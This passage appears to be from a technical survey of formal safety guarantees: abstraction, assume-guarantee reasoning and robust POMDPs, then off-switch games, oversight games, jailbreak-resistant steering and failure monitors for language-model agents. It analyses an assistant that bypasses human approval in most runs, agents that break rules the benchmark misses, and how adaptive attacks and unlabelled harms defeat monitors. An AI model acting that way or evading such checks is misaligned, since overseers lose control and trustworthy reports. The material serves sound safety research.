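Bisimulation requires two systems to behave alike, whereas a *simulation relation* requires only that one system, the abstraction, can imitate everything the real system does. The relation is a set of pairs (s, t), where s is a real state and t an abstract one. In the definition from *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, paired states have the same labels, and for every distribution μ over next states that the real system can produce from s, the abstraction can produce a matching distribution ν from t.

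Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke (2012), in *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems*, express the matching with weights. The weight w(s′, t′) is the part of μ(s′) that is matched with ν(t′). The weights for each s′ add up to μ(s′), those for each t′ add up to ν(t′), and only pairs in the relation may have a positive weight. An abstract transition with probability 0.98 can therefore match two real ones with probabilities 0.6 and 0.38. An algorithm can find the largest simulation relation in polynomial time by starting with every pair of states and removing pairs that break the conditions.

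For example, an abstraction of a server might have three states: "working", "finished" and "data lost". From "working", the server can either complete the job, which leads to "finished" with probability 98% and "data lost" with probability 2%, or hang, which leaves it in "working". One real server always completes the job and another always hangs. The abstraction simulates both. Its highest probability of data loss is 2%, which neither real server exceeds. Its highest probability of finishing is 98%, but the server that hangs never finishes.

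The limit on data loss carries over because the abstraction can copy any real run. Let xₙ(s) and yₙ(t) be the highest probabilities of reaching a bad state within n steps in the real system and in the abstraction. Then xₙ(s) ≤ yₙ(t) for every pair (s, t). For n = 0 this holds because the labels match. If it holds for n, then for any real distribution μ from a state that is not bad:

Σ μ(s′) xₙ(s′) = Σ w(s′, t′) xₙ(s′) ≤ Σ w(s′, t′) yₙ(t′) = Σ ν(t′) yₙ(t′) ≤ yₙ₊₁(t)

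The same argument gives an upper limit on the expected total penalty, as long as no real state has a larger penalty than the abstract states it is paired with. Simulation relations can therefore give guarantees for both reachability and cumulative reward.

A guarantee of reaching a goal can carry over from the abstraction to the real system if it holds for everything the abstraction might do and the real system cannot stop partway. The abstraction-refinement paper allows a transition's probabilities to add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that nothing more happens. Under that definition, a server that crashes in the "working" state is a valid match even for an abstraction that always finishes.

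### Refining an abstraction

The abstraction can be very coarse at first. In the backup example, a designer could merge "backup intact" and "backup corrupt" into one state. The merged state has the transitions of both, so deletion may lead to "finished" or to "data lost", and the highest probability of loss is 100%. If the limit is 10%, the model checker returns a counterexample in which the backup is always corrupt. The real system can't reproduce it, because only a tenth of backups are corrupt, so the algorithm splits the merged state and checks again. The highest probability of loss is now 10%, which meets the limit. If the real system could have reproduced the counterexample, the algorithm would have reported a violation.

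The abstraction-refinement paper uses small decision processes as counterexamples, together with the relation that links them to the abstraction, because lists of runs, trees and Markov chains are not always sufficient for its logic. Finding the smallest such counterexample is NP-complete, but a polynomial-time algorithm finds one from which nothing more can be removed.

When the state is hidden, the relation must also account for observations. In the example with two doors and a sign, an abstraction that merged the sign's two readings would put the highest probability of meeting the danger at 0.5, although an agent that reads the sign can meet it with certainty. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for POMDPs* (Zhang, Wu and Lin, 2017) presents what it describes as the first method of this kind for POMDPs. Its simulation relation accounts for what the agent can observe, and the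 paper proves that this relation preserves part of PCTL, the logic of nested probability limits.

The method applies only to rules with a time limit, such as "no data loss within 1,000 steps". *Supervisor Synthesis of POMDP based on Automata Learning* (2017), by the same researchers, explains that most rules about infinite runs are undecidable for POMDPs, but a time limit makes them decidable. That paper also constructs a supervisor, an automaton that reads observations and actions and permits one or more actions after each history. Both methods cover reachability within a deadline but not reward.

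### Separating the agent's choices from the environment's

In the three-state example, the promise to finish failed because the abstraction treated hanging and completing as options without specifying who chooses between them. An *alternating simulation* keeps the agent's actions apart from the environment's disturbances. *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) defines one with two layers of matching:

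- For every action that the abstraction offers the agent, the real system has an action that carries it out.
- For every disturbance that can follow in the real system, the abstraction has a disturbance with a matching result.

The agent can then guarantee in reality anything it can guarantee in the abstraction. If hanging is a disturbance, the three-state abstraction correctly gives no guarantee about finishing. A designer who removed hanging from the abstraction would get a guarantee of 98%, but the abstraction would no longer match the server, which can hang.

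In *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to systems with continuous states, such as positions and speeds. They divide the space into regions and make each region an abstract state. The action "steer towards region j" is available in a region only if some control input achieves it from every point there. Random noise then moves the system, and the chance of landing in each region depends on the exact point the agent steered to. The abstraction therefore gives each transition a range of probabilities, which they estimate from samples of the noise.

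Every policy for the abstraction provably has a counterpart in the real system whose reach-avoid probability is at least as high as the worst case in the abstraction. For example, suppose each attempt to reach the goal succeeds with probability at least 0.85, enters an unsafe region with probability at most 0.05, and otherwise leaves the system where it was. In the worst case, the agent eventually reaches the goal with probability 0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.05), or about 94.4%. The real system does at least this well if all the estimated ranges are right, and the designer chooses the confidence level at which they are.

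The designer also needs to know how sharply the system's motion can change from point to point, and the noise must be independent at each step. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026), whose method builds the abstract states one dimension at a time, warns that guarantees may not transfer if the real system can do something the abstract model cannot reproduce. Nazeri and colleagues' theorem covers reach-avoid objectives but not reward.

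### Checking components separately

A file server has many components, and a model of the whole needs a state for every combination of their states. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* avoids building that model. In its simplest form, the rule has two premises:

- Component M₁ always satisfies the assumption A.
- Component M₂ satisfies the guarantee G whenever A holds.

It follows that M₁ and M₂ together satisfy G. Suppose M₁ is a backup service that corrupts at most 10% of backups, and M₂ is an agent that follows the one-check plan, including the check itself. If at most 10% of backups are corrupt, the agent loses data in at most 2% of runs, so the combined system does too. The team that runs the backup service can change its software without reanalyzing the agent, as long as the 10% limit still holds.

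*Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) applies the rule repeatedly to a chain of three components. The sender has a collision with probability below 0.1. If that bound holds, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8. If the channel's bound holds, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7. The whole system therefore delivers the message with probability at least 0.7.

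The proof takes any policy for the combined system and converts it into one for each component, by averaging over what happens in the other. Events within a component keep their probabilities under the new policy, and expected rewards stay the same. Since the premises hold for every policy, they hold for this one. The rule therefore covers both reachability and expected total reward. (For goals, it also needs a fairness condition, so that no component waits forever.)

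The rule can fail if the components' probabilities are uncertain. In an example from Mertens and colleagues, a component makes the same random move twice, and the probability q of the first outcome is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. Harm occurs if the first move has the first outcome and the second move has the other. If q is fixed, the probability of harm is at most q(1 − q), which never exceeds 0.25. But the other component changes state between the two moves, so q can differ between them in the combined model. If q is 0.9 for the first move and 0.1 for the second, the probability of harm is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. Mertens and colleagues prove that the rule holds if the uncertain probabilities may also depend on the history in each component and the set of possible distributions is convex.

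An assumption can also be a small system instead of a probability limit. Komuravelli and colleagues replace one component with an abstraction that simulates it, then check whether the abstraction and the other component together meet the specification. If the check fails, they use the counterexample to refine the abstraction. The number of rounds is at most the number of states in the replaced component.

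### Information that a component will not have

A policy for the combined system can normally depend on the state of every component. In the backup example, such a policy could use the backup service's internal state to delete only when the backup was intact, so analyzing the combined system would yield a guarantee that the agent can finish in 90% of runs and never lose data. The deployed agent can't follow that policy because it sees only the check's readings.

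Upper limits on harm don't have this problem, because a limit that holds for every policy with full information also holds for policies with less information. So the assume-guarantee rule is still sound if its premises hold for every policy.

More realistic analyses restrict the policies. *Late Weak Bisimulation for Markov Automata* (2012) describes *distributed schedulers*, under which each component makes its own choices using only what the other components have communicated to it. Such restrictions matter in security because a policy with access to a secret could reveal it through the order in which the components act, making a secure protocol look insecure. However, *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) notes, as Giro and D'Argenio also found, that such restrictions can make model checking undecidable.

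### Ranges of probabilities

A *robust POMDP* gives a range for each uncertain probability. An imaginary opponent, called nature, chooses the values in these ranges that are worst for the agent. Suppose 5% to 15% of backups are corrupt, and a corrupt backup passes each check with probability 0.1 to 0.3. In the worst case, the one-check plan loses data in 0.15 × 0.3 = 4.5% of runs, and the two-check plan in 0.15 × 0.3² = 1.35%. If the limit is 2%, only the two-check plan is acceptable throughout the ranges. The n-step error bound is cruder because it adds the largest error at every step, even if that error doesn't affect data loss.

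The result also depends on when nature has to choose. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) separates two assumptions about this. *Stickiness* determines when nature has to fix a value and whether it can change that value later. In the component example, stickiness accounted for the difference between 0.25 and 0.81. The *order of play* determines whether nature sees the agent's latest action before choosing.

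Suppose nature can make exactly one of two scripts destructive at each step. If nature moves first and the agent cannot see its choice, the agent can pick a script by coin toss and keep its data through that step with probability 1/2. If the agent moves first, nature makes the agent's chosen script destructive, and the agent always loses the data. A designer who reports a robust guarantee therefore has to state who moves first and whether the agent can see nature's choice.

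Robust POMDPs can have reachability or reward objectives. Latha and colleagues translate those with reward objectives into partially observable games, preserving the probability distribution of the rewards. A companion paper translates those with ω-regular objectives, which include reachability. An ordinary POMDP is a robust POMDP in which every probability range is a single number, so the undecidability results for POMDPs also apply to robust ones.

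Many algorithms for robust POMDPs also assume that the unknown probabilities for different states and actions can vary independently. This can be far too pessimistic. If one unknown fault affects the whole server, the probabilities in different states are linked, and their worst values may never occur together.

### A list of candidate environments

A *multi-environment model* keeps such links by listing complete candidate environments. One of them is the true environment for the whole run, but the agent doesn't know which. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of experts who disagree about how to model an endangered bird species. The designer can judge a policy by its average result, weighting each candidate by its prior probability, or by its result in the candidate where it does worst.

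Suppose an agent has to move a data set with one of two tools, and the server has one of two file systems. The table gives the probability that the data survive.

| Choice | File system 1 | File system 2 | Average with an 80% prior on file system 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.3 |
| Tool B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| Tool A with probability 0.25, otherwise B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

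With the 80% prior, tool A is best, but it usually destroys the data if the server has file system 2. The mixture guarantees a 0.6 probability that the data survive on either file system, and no policy guarantees more. Maximizing the worst-case probability can therefore require a random choice, which is never necessary with a prior and a single objective. If the reward is 1 when the data survive and 0 otherwise, these probabilities are also the expected rewards.

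*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) proves that the worst-case value equals the lowest value over all priors. In the example, when file system 1 has prior probability x, tool A scores 0.3 + 0.6x and tool B scores 0.7 − 0.2x. The higher of the two scores is lowest at x = 0.5, where both are 0.6.

They also prove that the two standards agree on whether the value is 1. If every candidate has a prior of at least 10%, a policy with an average failure probability of 0.1% has a failure probability of at most 1% in any candidate. The agent can therefore make the worst-case failure probability as small as it likes by making the average small enough.

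The agent can often identify its environment during the run. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a deck of cards that the agent may sample and reshuffle as often as it likes. If one card is missing, the agent can wait until it has seen the other 51 and then name the missing one, which succeeds with probability 1. If the deck instead has a duplicate of one card, the agent can name the card it has seen most often. Its probability of success approaches 1 with more samples but never reaches it.

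An agent that has ruled out an environment never has to consider it again, as *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) explains. This makes some problems easier than they are for general POMDPs. If the agent sees the state but not which environment it is in, Chatterjee and colleagues can decide whether the worst-case value is 1 and approximate the value to any precision. Their results cover reachability, avoidance and other ω-regular rules, but the approximation can take memory doubly exponential in the size of the problem.

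Fijalkow and colleagues point out that, with a prior, the model is a POMDP whose hidden part never changes. Bordais and Raskin give an algorithm that approximates its value in at most exponential space. They also prove that any POMDP in which the agent's uncertainty, measured by entropy, never grows reduces to a model of this type.

The backup example is such a model, with one environment where the backup is intact (prior 90%) and one where it is corrupt (prior 10%). The one-check plan loses data in 2% of runs on average, but in 20% of runs in the worst case, where the backup is corrupt.

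If the state within each environment is hidden too, the agent needs a separate belief for each candidate environment. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) prove that maximizing the worst-case total reward over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single POMDP. One reason is that a mixture of at most n deterministic policies is enough for n environments. In one of their examples, tossing a coin to choose between the actions that are best in each environment guarantees 0.5, but choosing the same way between two other actions, neither of which is best in any environment, guarantees 0.75.

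These algorithms maximise reward, but they can also bound the probability that an event happens before a deadline if the event is given a reward of 1 or −1. Bovy and colleagues warn that with general rewards, the robust policy may be biased towards one expert's environment if that expert uses larger numbers than another. Probabilities of data loss avoid this problem because they are already on the same scale.

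A designer who accepts an approximate answer can use a long list of candidate environments. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that alternates between finding the worst environment for the current finite-memory policy and improving the policy in that environment. The method handled more than 100,000 candidates, and its policies generalised better to unseen environments than those of other methods. However, the worst-case guarantee applies only if the true environment is on the list.

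### Intervals from data

If nobody can list the candidates, a designer can estimate the environment's behaviour from data and measure how wrong the estimates are. *Conformal prediction* does this without assuming a particular probability distribution. Suppose a learned model predicts a drone's next position, and the designer measures its error on 99 positions that were not used to train it. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. So with probability at least 95%, the next error is no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99, and the true position lies within that distance of the prediction.

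*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) computes such an interval for each time step and then verifies that the system stays safe for every position inside the intervals. If verification succeeds, the system can become unsafe only when an interval does not contain the true position, so the designer can bound the probability of harm.

A longer horizon needs more data. If each of 50 intervals misses with probability at most 0.1%, all of them hold with probability at least 95%. By the ranking argument, an interval that reliable requires at least 999 measured errors. Ma and colleagues therefore train policies both to extend the horizon over which safety can be verified and to earn a high reward. They tested the approach in seven settings, including lane following and drone control. The guarantee covers avoidance of unsafe states up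 to the horizon. The policy optimises the reward without a comparable guarantee, so the reward is called *nominal*.

The ranking argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the old and new errors carries no information. Changing the policy can break this condition, because the drone may then visit places where the model is less accurate. The designer has to measure the errors again under the new policy or account for the change in some other way.

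Even when the condition holds, the 95% is an average over all situations. Suppose 90% of flights take place by day. If the intervals always hold by day but only half the time at night, they still hold 95% of the time overall. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that a conformal set need not be close to the full set of states the system can reach. A dangerous state may lie far outside the conformal set if the system reaches it rarely enough.

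## What changes when people and language models are part of the system?

A person who can approve or stop an agent's actions is part of its environment, but fixed transition probabilities describe that person poorly, because what people do depends on what they have seen and what they infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent is built on a language model, nobody can list its states, so someone has to choose what counts as a state, and which states are bad, before either a reachability or a cumulative-reward objective can be defined.

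### When a shared payoff favours not asking

In the off-switch game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) finds that a robot has an incentive to let the human switch it off if it is uncertain what the human wants and the human is somewhat rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational.

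This can change if the assistant knows something that the human doesn't. Garber and colleagues introduced a partially observable version of the game in 2025, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts it. The assistant and the human share a payoff, but each receives a separate observation of the hidden state.

For example, suppose the assistant can find out for certain whether the backup is intact, but only the human knows whether anybody still needs the data. The backup is corrupt with probability 0.1, and somebody needs the data with probability 0.5, independently. Stopping is worth 0, and deletion is worth:

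| | Nobody needs the data | Somebody needs the data |
|---|---|---|
| Backup intact | 10 | 4, because somebody has to restore the data |
| Backup corrupt | 10 | −100 |

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the backup. When somebody needs the data, approval is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 100 = −6.4, so a rational human refuses. The expected payoff of always waiting is 0.5 × 10 = 5.

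The assistant can do better by deleting without approval when the backup is intact and waiting for approval only when it is corrupt. With an intact backup, deletion is worth 7 on average. With a corrupt one, waiting is worth 5 on average, because the human approves deletion only if nobody needs the data. The expected payoff is therefore 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.8, as much as a single player who saw everything could get. Although the human makes no mistakes, an assistant that maximises the shared payoff still bypasses the human in 90% of runs.

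Nayebi credits Garber and colleagues with showing that giving the human more information can make the assistant wait less often. This happens in the example. If the human did not know whether anybody needed the data, the assistant could wait when the backup was intact and switch itself off when the backup was corrupt. The human would infer from the waiting that the backup was intact, and approve. This policy earns 6.3, the most possible without knowing whether anybody needs the data, so the assistant could wait in 90% of runs without losing any reward. When the human does know, the best policy waits in only 10% of runs.

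### Deference as an avoidance objective

A designer could make "deleted without approval" a bad state and require that the assistant never enter it. The assistant may still switch itself off, so the best policy under this requirement is to wait when the backup is intact and switch off when it is corrupt. The requirement lowers the expected payoff by only 0.5, but the human approves every request. A stricter rule, under which the assistant must always wait, lowers the expected payoff by 1.8.

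The two rules protect differently against errors in the assistant's check. Suppose a corrupt backup passes the check with probability 0.2, while an intact one always passes:

| Assistant's policy | Payoff, perfect check | Payoff, faulty check | Destroys needed data, faulty check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act if intact, wait if corrupt | 6.8 | 5.8 | 1% of runs |
| Wait if intact, switch off if corrupt | 6.3 | 5.4 | 1% of runs |
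| Always wait | 5 | 5 | never |

Requiring approval therefore provides no protection here if the human infers from each request that deletion is safe. Always waiting does provide protection, because the human then relies on their own knowledge and refuses whenever somebody needs the data. But always waiting has a higher expected payoff than the first policy only if the check misses more than 36% of corrupt backups.

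Nayebi's version also lets the assistant send messages. If the assistant truthfully reports the backup's condition and the human believes the report, always waiting earns the full 6.8. But the human then depends on the assistant's check again, so a wrong report can lead to the same loss.

Nayebi expresses deference as a reward instead of an avoidance objective. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five terms: deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects, and usefulness. Waiting scores +1 for deference, and acting alone or switching off scores −1. If the task payoff never exceeds B in size, one condition on the weights is

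α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

With this and two similar conditions, no gain in usefulness can outweigh deference in a single round, whatever each player observes.

Over many rounds, the theorem applies only with extreme discounting, with a discount factor γ below 1/9. It requires three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ ÷ (1 − γ), where M is the sum of the first four weights and Bα₅. One of these margins is smaller than α₄, while M is more than four times α₄ because the weights are in decreasing order. The requirement can therefore hold only if 8γ ÷ (1 − γ) is below 1, which gives the 1/9 limit. An avoidance objective needs no such condition, and a designer can enforce it by blocking every unapproved deletion.

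### A robot that misreads the human

A shared payoff can also fail when the human can correct a robot only by acting. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a human and a robot who take turns placing blocks. The target is one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. Two blocks are already stacked. The shape the human wants needs the next block at the side, while the other shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

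A robot using standard goal inference assumes that the human acts as if working alone. A human who wanted the first shape would always place the next block at the side, and one who wanted the second would do so half the time. A block at the side therefore only doubles the odds of the first shape. If the human wants the first shape but the robot starts with more than a 2/3 belief in the second, the robot still considers the second more likely after seeing that block. It then puts a block on top, which completes the wrong shape. If the human puts a block on top instead, the robot puts one at the side and also completes the wrong shape.

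From that belief, the probability of reaching the wrong shape is 1 whatever the human does, even though both players want the same thing. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this by having the robot treat the human's move as a deliberate signal. In the class of problems they study, one move then identifies the goal, whatever the robot believed beforehand.

### Learning when to ask

An agent that asked before every action would take too much of a person's time. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an agent chooses at each step between acting and asking, while a human chooses between trusting and overseeing. The human can intervene only if the agent asks. Both receive the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing.

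Overman and Bayati prove that if some pair of policies avoids unsafe actions with certainty, then one such pair needs the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight alone without risking an unsafe action. They first treat safety as a constraint, then show that, under a further condition, a large enough penalty gives the same solution. If each correction loses at most ε of the original task's value, the total loss is at most ε ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or 100ε when γ = 0.99.

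In a grid world with lava on the agent's usual route, the human knew only how to pick a random action that avoided the lava. Violations fell from about 15% to zero during training, and the players ended up asking and overseeing about 28% of the time.

Overman and Bayati also tested language models on 144 scenarios involving tools such as email and payment services. They reduced each scenario to between seven and ten states and assigned a probability and severity of harm to each risky one. A second language model played the human. The theorems assume that both players see the state and that the list of unsafe actions is correct, so they don't cover cases where the annotations omit a risk or a real person overlooks one.

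### Correcting a language model instead of blocking it

A filter that blocks a dangerous output also stops the task, while a correction may let the agent continue. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, apply a method from control theory to a language model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that one of its layers computes at each token (a word or part of a word). They train a second network to compute a score b(h) for each hidden state h, with negative scores for unsafe states. If the score is negative, the method replaces the model's latest change in hidden state with the closest change u that satisfies

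∇b(h) · u + αb(h) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇b(h) points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and α sets the strength of the correction. A state inside the safe region may approach the boundary but not cross it, and a state outside the region must move back toward it. With α = 0.01, the default in the main experiments, the violation must shrink by only 1% per token, so halving it can take 69 tokens.

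Tran and colleagues tested four open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They trained the safety scores on 320 harmful behaviours and tested them on 80 others. On Ministral-8B, the success rate of nine standard attacks fell from 51.2% to 0.8%. Attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more often, 19.6% of the time on Ministral-8B and 53% on Gemma-2-9B. The table shows the effect of α on Qwen2-1.5B.

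| Strength α | Standard attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed | Refuses harmless prompts | Knowledge test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 23.9% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% |

At high strength, the correction mostly produces refusals. Even at α = 0.01, one model's score on mathematics problems fell from 24.9% to 13.0%, though the other three models lost less than two points.

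The theorem covers the model's hidden state, under a local approximation of how that state changes. Tran and colleagues state that it holds only if the learned score captures the intended safety property. An automatic classifier labels which responses are harmful, so the score can at best reproduce those labels. The score also can't detect a fact that the model has not observed. If two runs of the backup agent contain the same text, the model has the same hidden state in both, so b(h) is the same even if only one backup is corrupt.

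*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for a simpler model. Its filter keeps a toxicity score a fixed distance below the limit to leave room for errors. If the limit is 0.5, the margin is 0.1 and the filter's estimate of the score is off by at most 0.03, the true score never exceeds 0.43. However, the proof treats the model's layers as continuous time and leaves out the random choice of tokens, so Singh and colleagues do not claim the guarantee for deployed models.

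### Rules learned from one-bit danger signals

Tran and colleagues label whole responses, so every token of a harmful response counts as unsafe, even a harmless opening. *TraCeS* (2025) addresses the same problem for agents that act in many steps by learning, from one label per run, how much each step contributed to a violation. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) has a person stop a run when it becomes unsafe, which also shows roughly when the danger arose. In both cases, the person only judges what is "safe" or "unsafe", without writing down the rule.

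Such labels carry little information when danger is rare. If 2% of runs are unsafe, each label carries at most 0.14 bits on average. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely rules takes about 10 bits, so it needs at least 71 labelled runs, even if every label is right. The labels also can't show which of two events is dangerous if the two always occur together. If the backup agent always checks just before deleting, "deleting is dangerous" and "checking is dangerous" fit the labels equally well.

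People can also label only the harm they notice. If they miss half the losses under the one-check plan, the agent appears to lose data in 1% of runs when it actually does so in 2%. A learner can therefore meet a 1% limit on labelled losses while its actual losses exceed 1%, and the labels would not show this.

Researchers often use conformal prediction to turn learned danger scores into guarantees. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a learned model predicts whether a robot's next few actions will spill a bottle, and a shield rejects the actions if the predicted probability is too high. If old and new runs are exchangeable, the shield has at most probability α of accepting a sequence that would cause a spill, where the designer chooses α.

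That limit applies to each proposal, so small risks can add up over a run. If α is 5% and one proposal in ten would cause a spill, up to 0.5% of proposals can pass the shield and cause one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise says that calibrating each step of a language model agent separately gives no guarantee for the whole run. It adds that an agent's own actions change the distribution of what it encounters, which breaks exchangeability.

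### Estimating the risk of failure during a run

A monitor could instead estimate the probability that the current run will reach a bad outcome. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains such a monitor on logs to estimate the probability that a run will end in failure within H more steps, which is a reachability probability with a deadline. The data come from four benchmarks and cover 39 language models.

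The only labels are each benchmark's final verdicts of success or failure. For each step, the method records the action, the tool and the result, then assigns the step to one of 16 or 32 learned event types. A small neural network updates the estimated risk from the sequence of events. A second algorithm builds a finite automaton from the same events by merging histories with similar risks. In one run that failed at step 20, the monitor raised its first alarm at step 13.

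Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger a false alarm. The monitor then caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. The statistical guarantee covers only the average false-alarm rate, not missed failures. They have not measured performance on new tasks or agents.

The automata had only 5 to 32 states on average, yet kept about 91% of the neural monitor's score for ranking risky moments above safe ones. But their states still merge histories with different risks. One state had an estimated risk of 13.8%. Adding the rule that an agent must read data between any two changes split it into three cases, with risks of 9.8%, 15.8% and 30.8%. The merged state therefore fails the condition for an exact embedding. An automaton can also join parts of different runs into a path that no agent has taken, so Huang and colleagues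 checked every violation it flagged against the original log.

A benchmark can label a run a success even though the agent broke a rule. Huang and colleagues wrote five rules for a simulated shop, such as cancelling an order only while it is pending. Agents broke at least one rule in 40 of 359 runs, and the benchmark counted 21 of those 40 as successes. A monitor trained only on the benchmark's labels would get no signal that the violations in those 21 runs were dangerous.

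How early a monitor can give a useful warning depends on the task and the signal. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested measures of uncertainty, such as the agent's stated confidence, on five models doing long research tasks. They rated each measure by the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a failed run than to a successful one, where 0.5 is chance. Halfway through a run, no measure scored above 0.60 on average. At the end, stated confidence scored 0.85.

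Li and colleagues attribute the difference partly to changes of direction. In one benchmark, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. Low confidence in an approach that the agent later abandons is a poor guide to its final answer. A better monitor may not fix this, because if the outcome depends on choices the agent has not made yet, even the exact probability of failure may be similar for most runs at the halfway point. Li and colleagues found that restarting after a low-confidence final answer worked better than intervening midway. Restarting suits a research question, but it comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as deleting data.

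### Harm too rare to appear in a small test

Logs also contain little evidence about harm that occurs once in 10,000 runs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of such rare harm in a model's response to a single request. They alter the model to make harmful outputs more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful output x by p(x) ÷ q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the original model and q(x) is its probability under the altered one.

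Suppose a harmful output has probability 0.0001 in the original model and 0.1 in the altered one. Of 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 are harmful, and each has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001. The estimated probability for the original model is then 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500 = 0.0001. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, they would probably contain no harmful output. In the reported tests, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

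The same weighting could in principle work for an agent's whole run, because the environment's transition probabilities are the same for both models and cancel in the ratio. But the weight for a run is the product of the ratios at each step, so the weights become more uneven and the estimate less reliable as runs get longer.

Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

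Another model judged which answers were harmful, and small error rates matter at this scale. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would make 63% of requests appear to produce harm. The judge's error rate was probably lower than that, since it flagged answers to only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. Even so, the estimates measure only the probability of an output that the judge calls harmful, and not what happens after somebody acts on it.

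The risk in deployment also depends on what people ask. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues found that the highest probabilities in a sample of requests grow predictably with sample size. They used this to forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.
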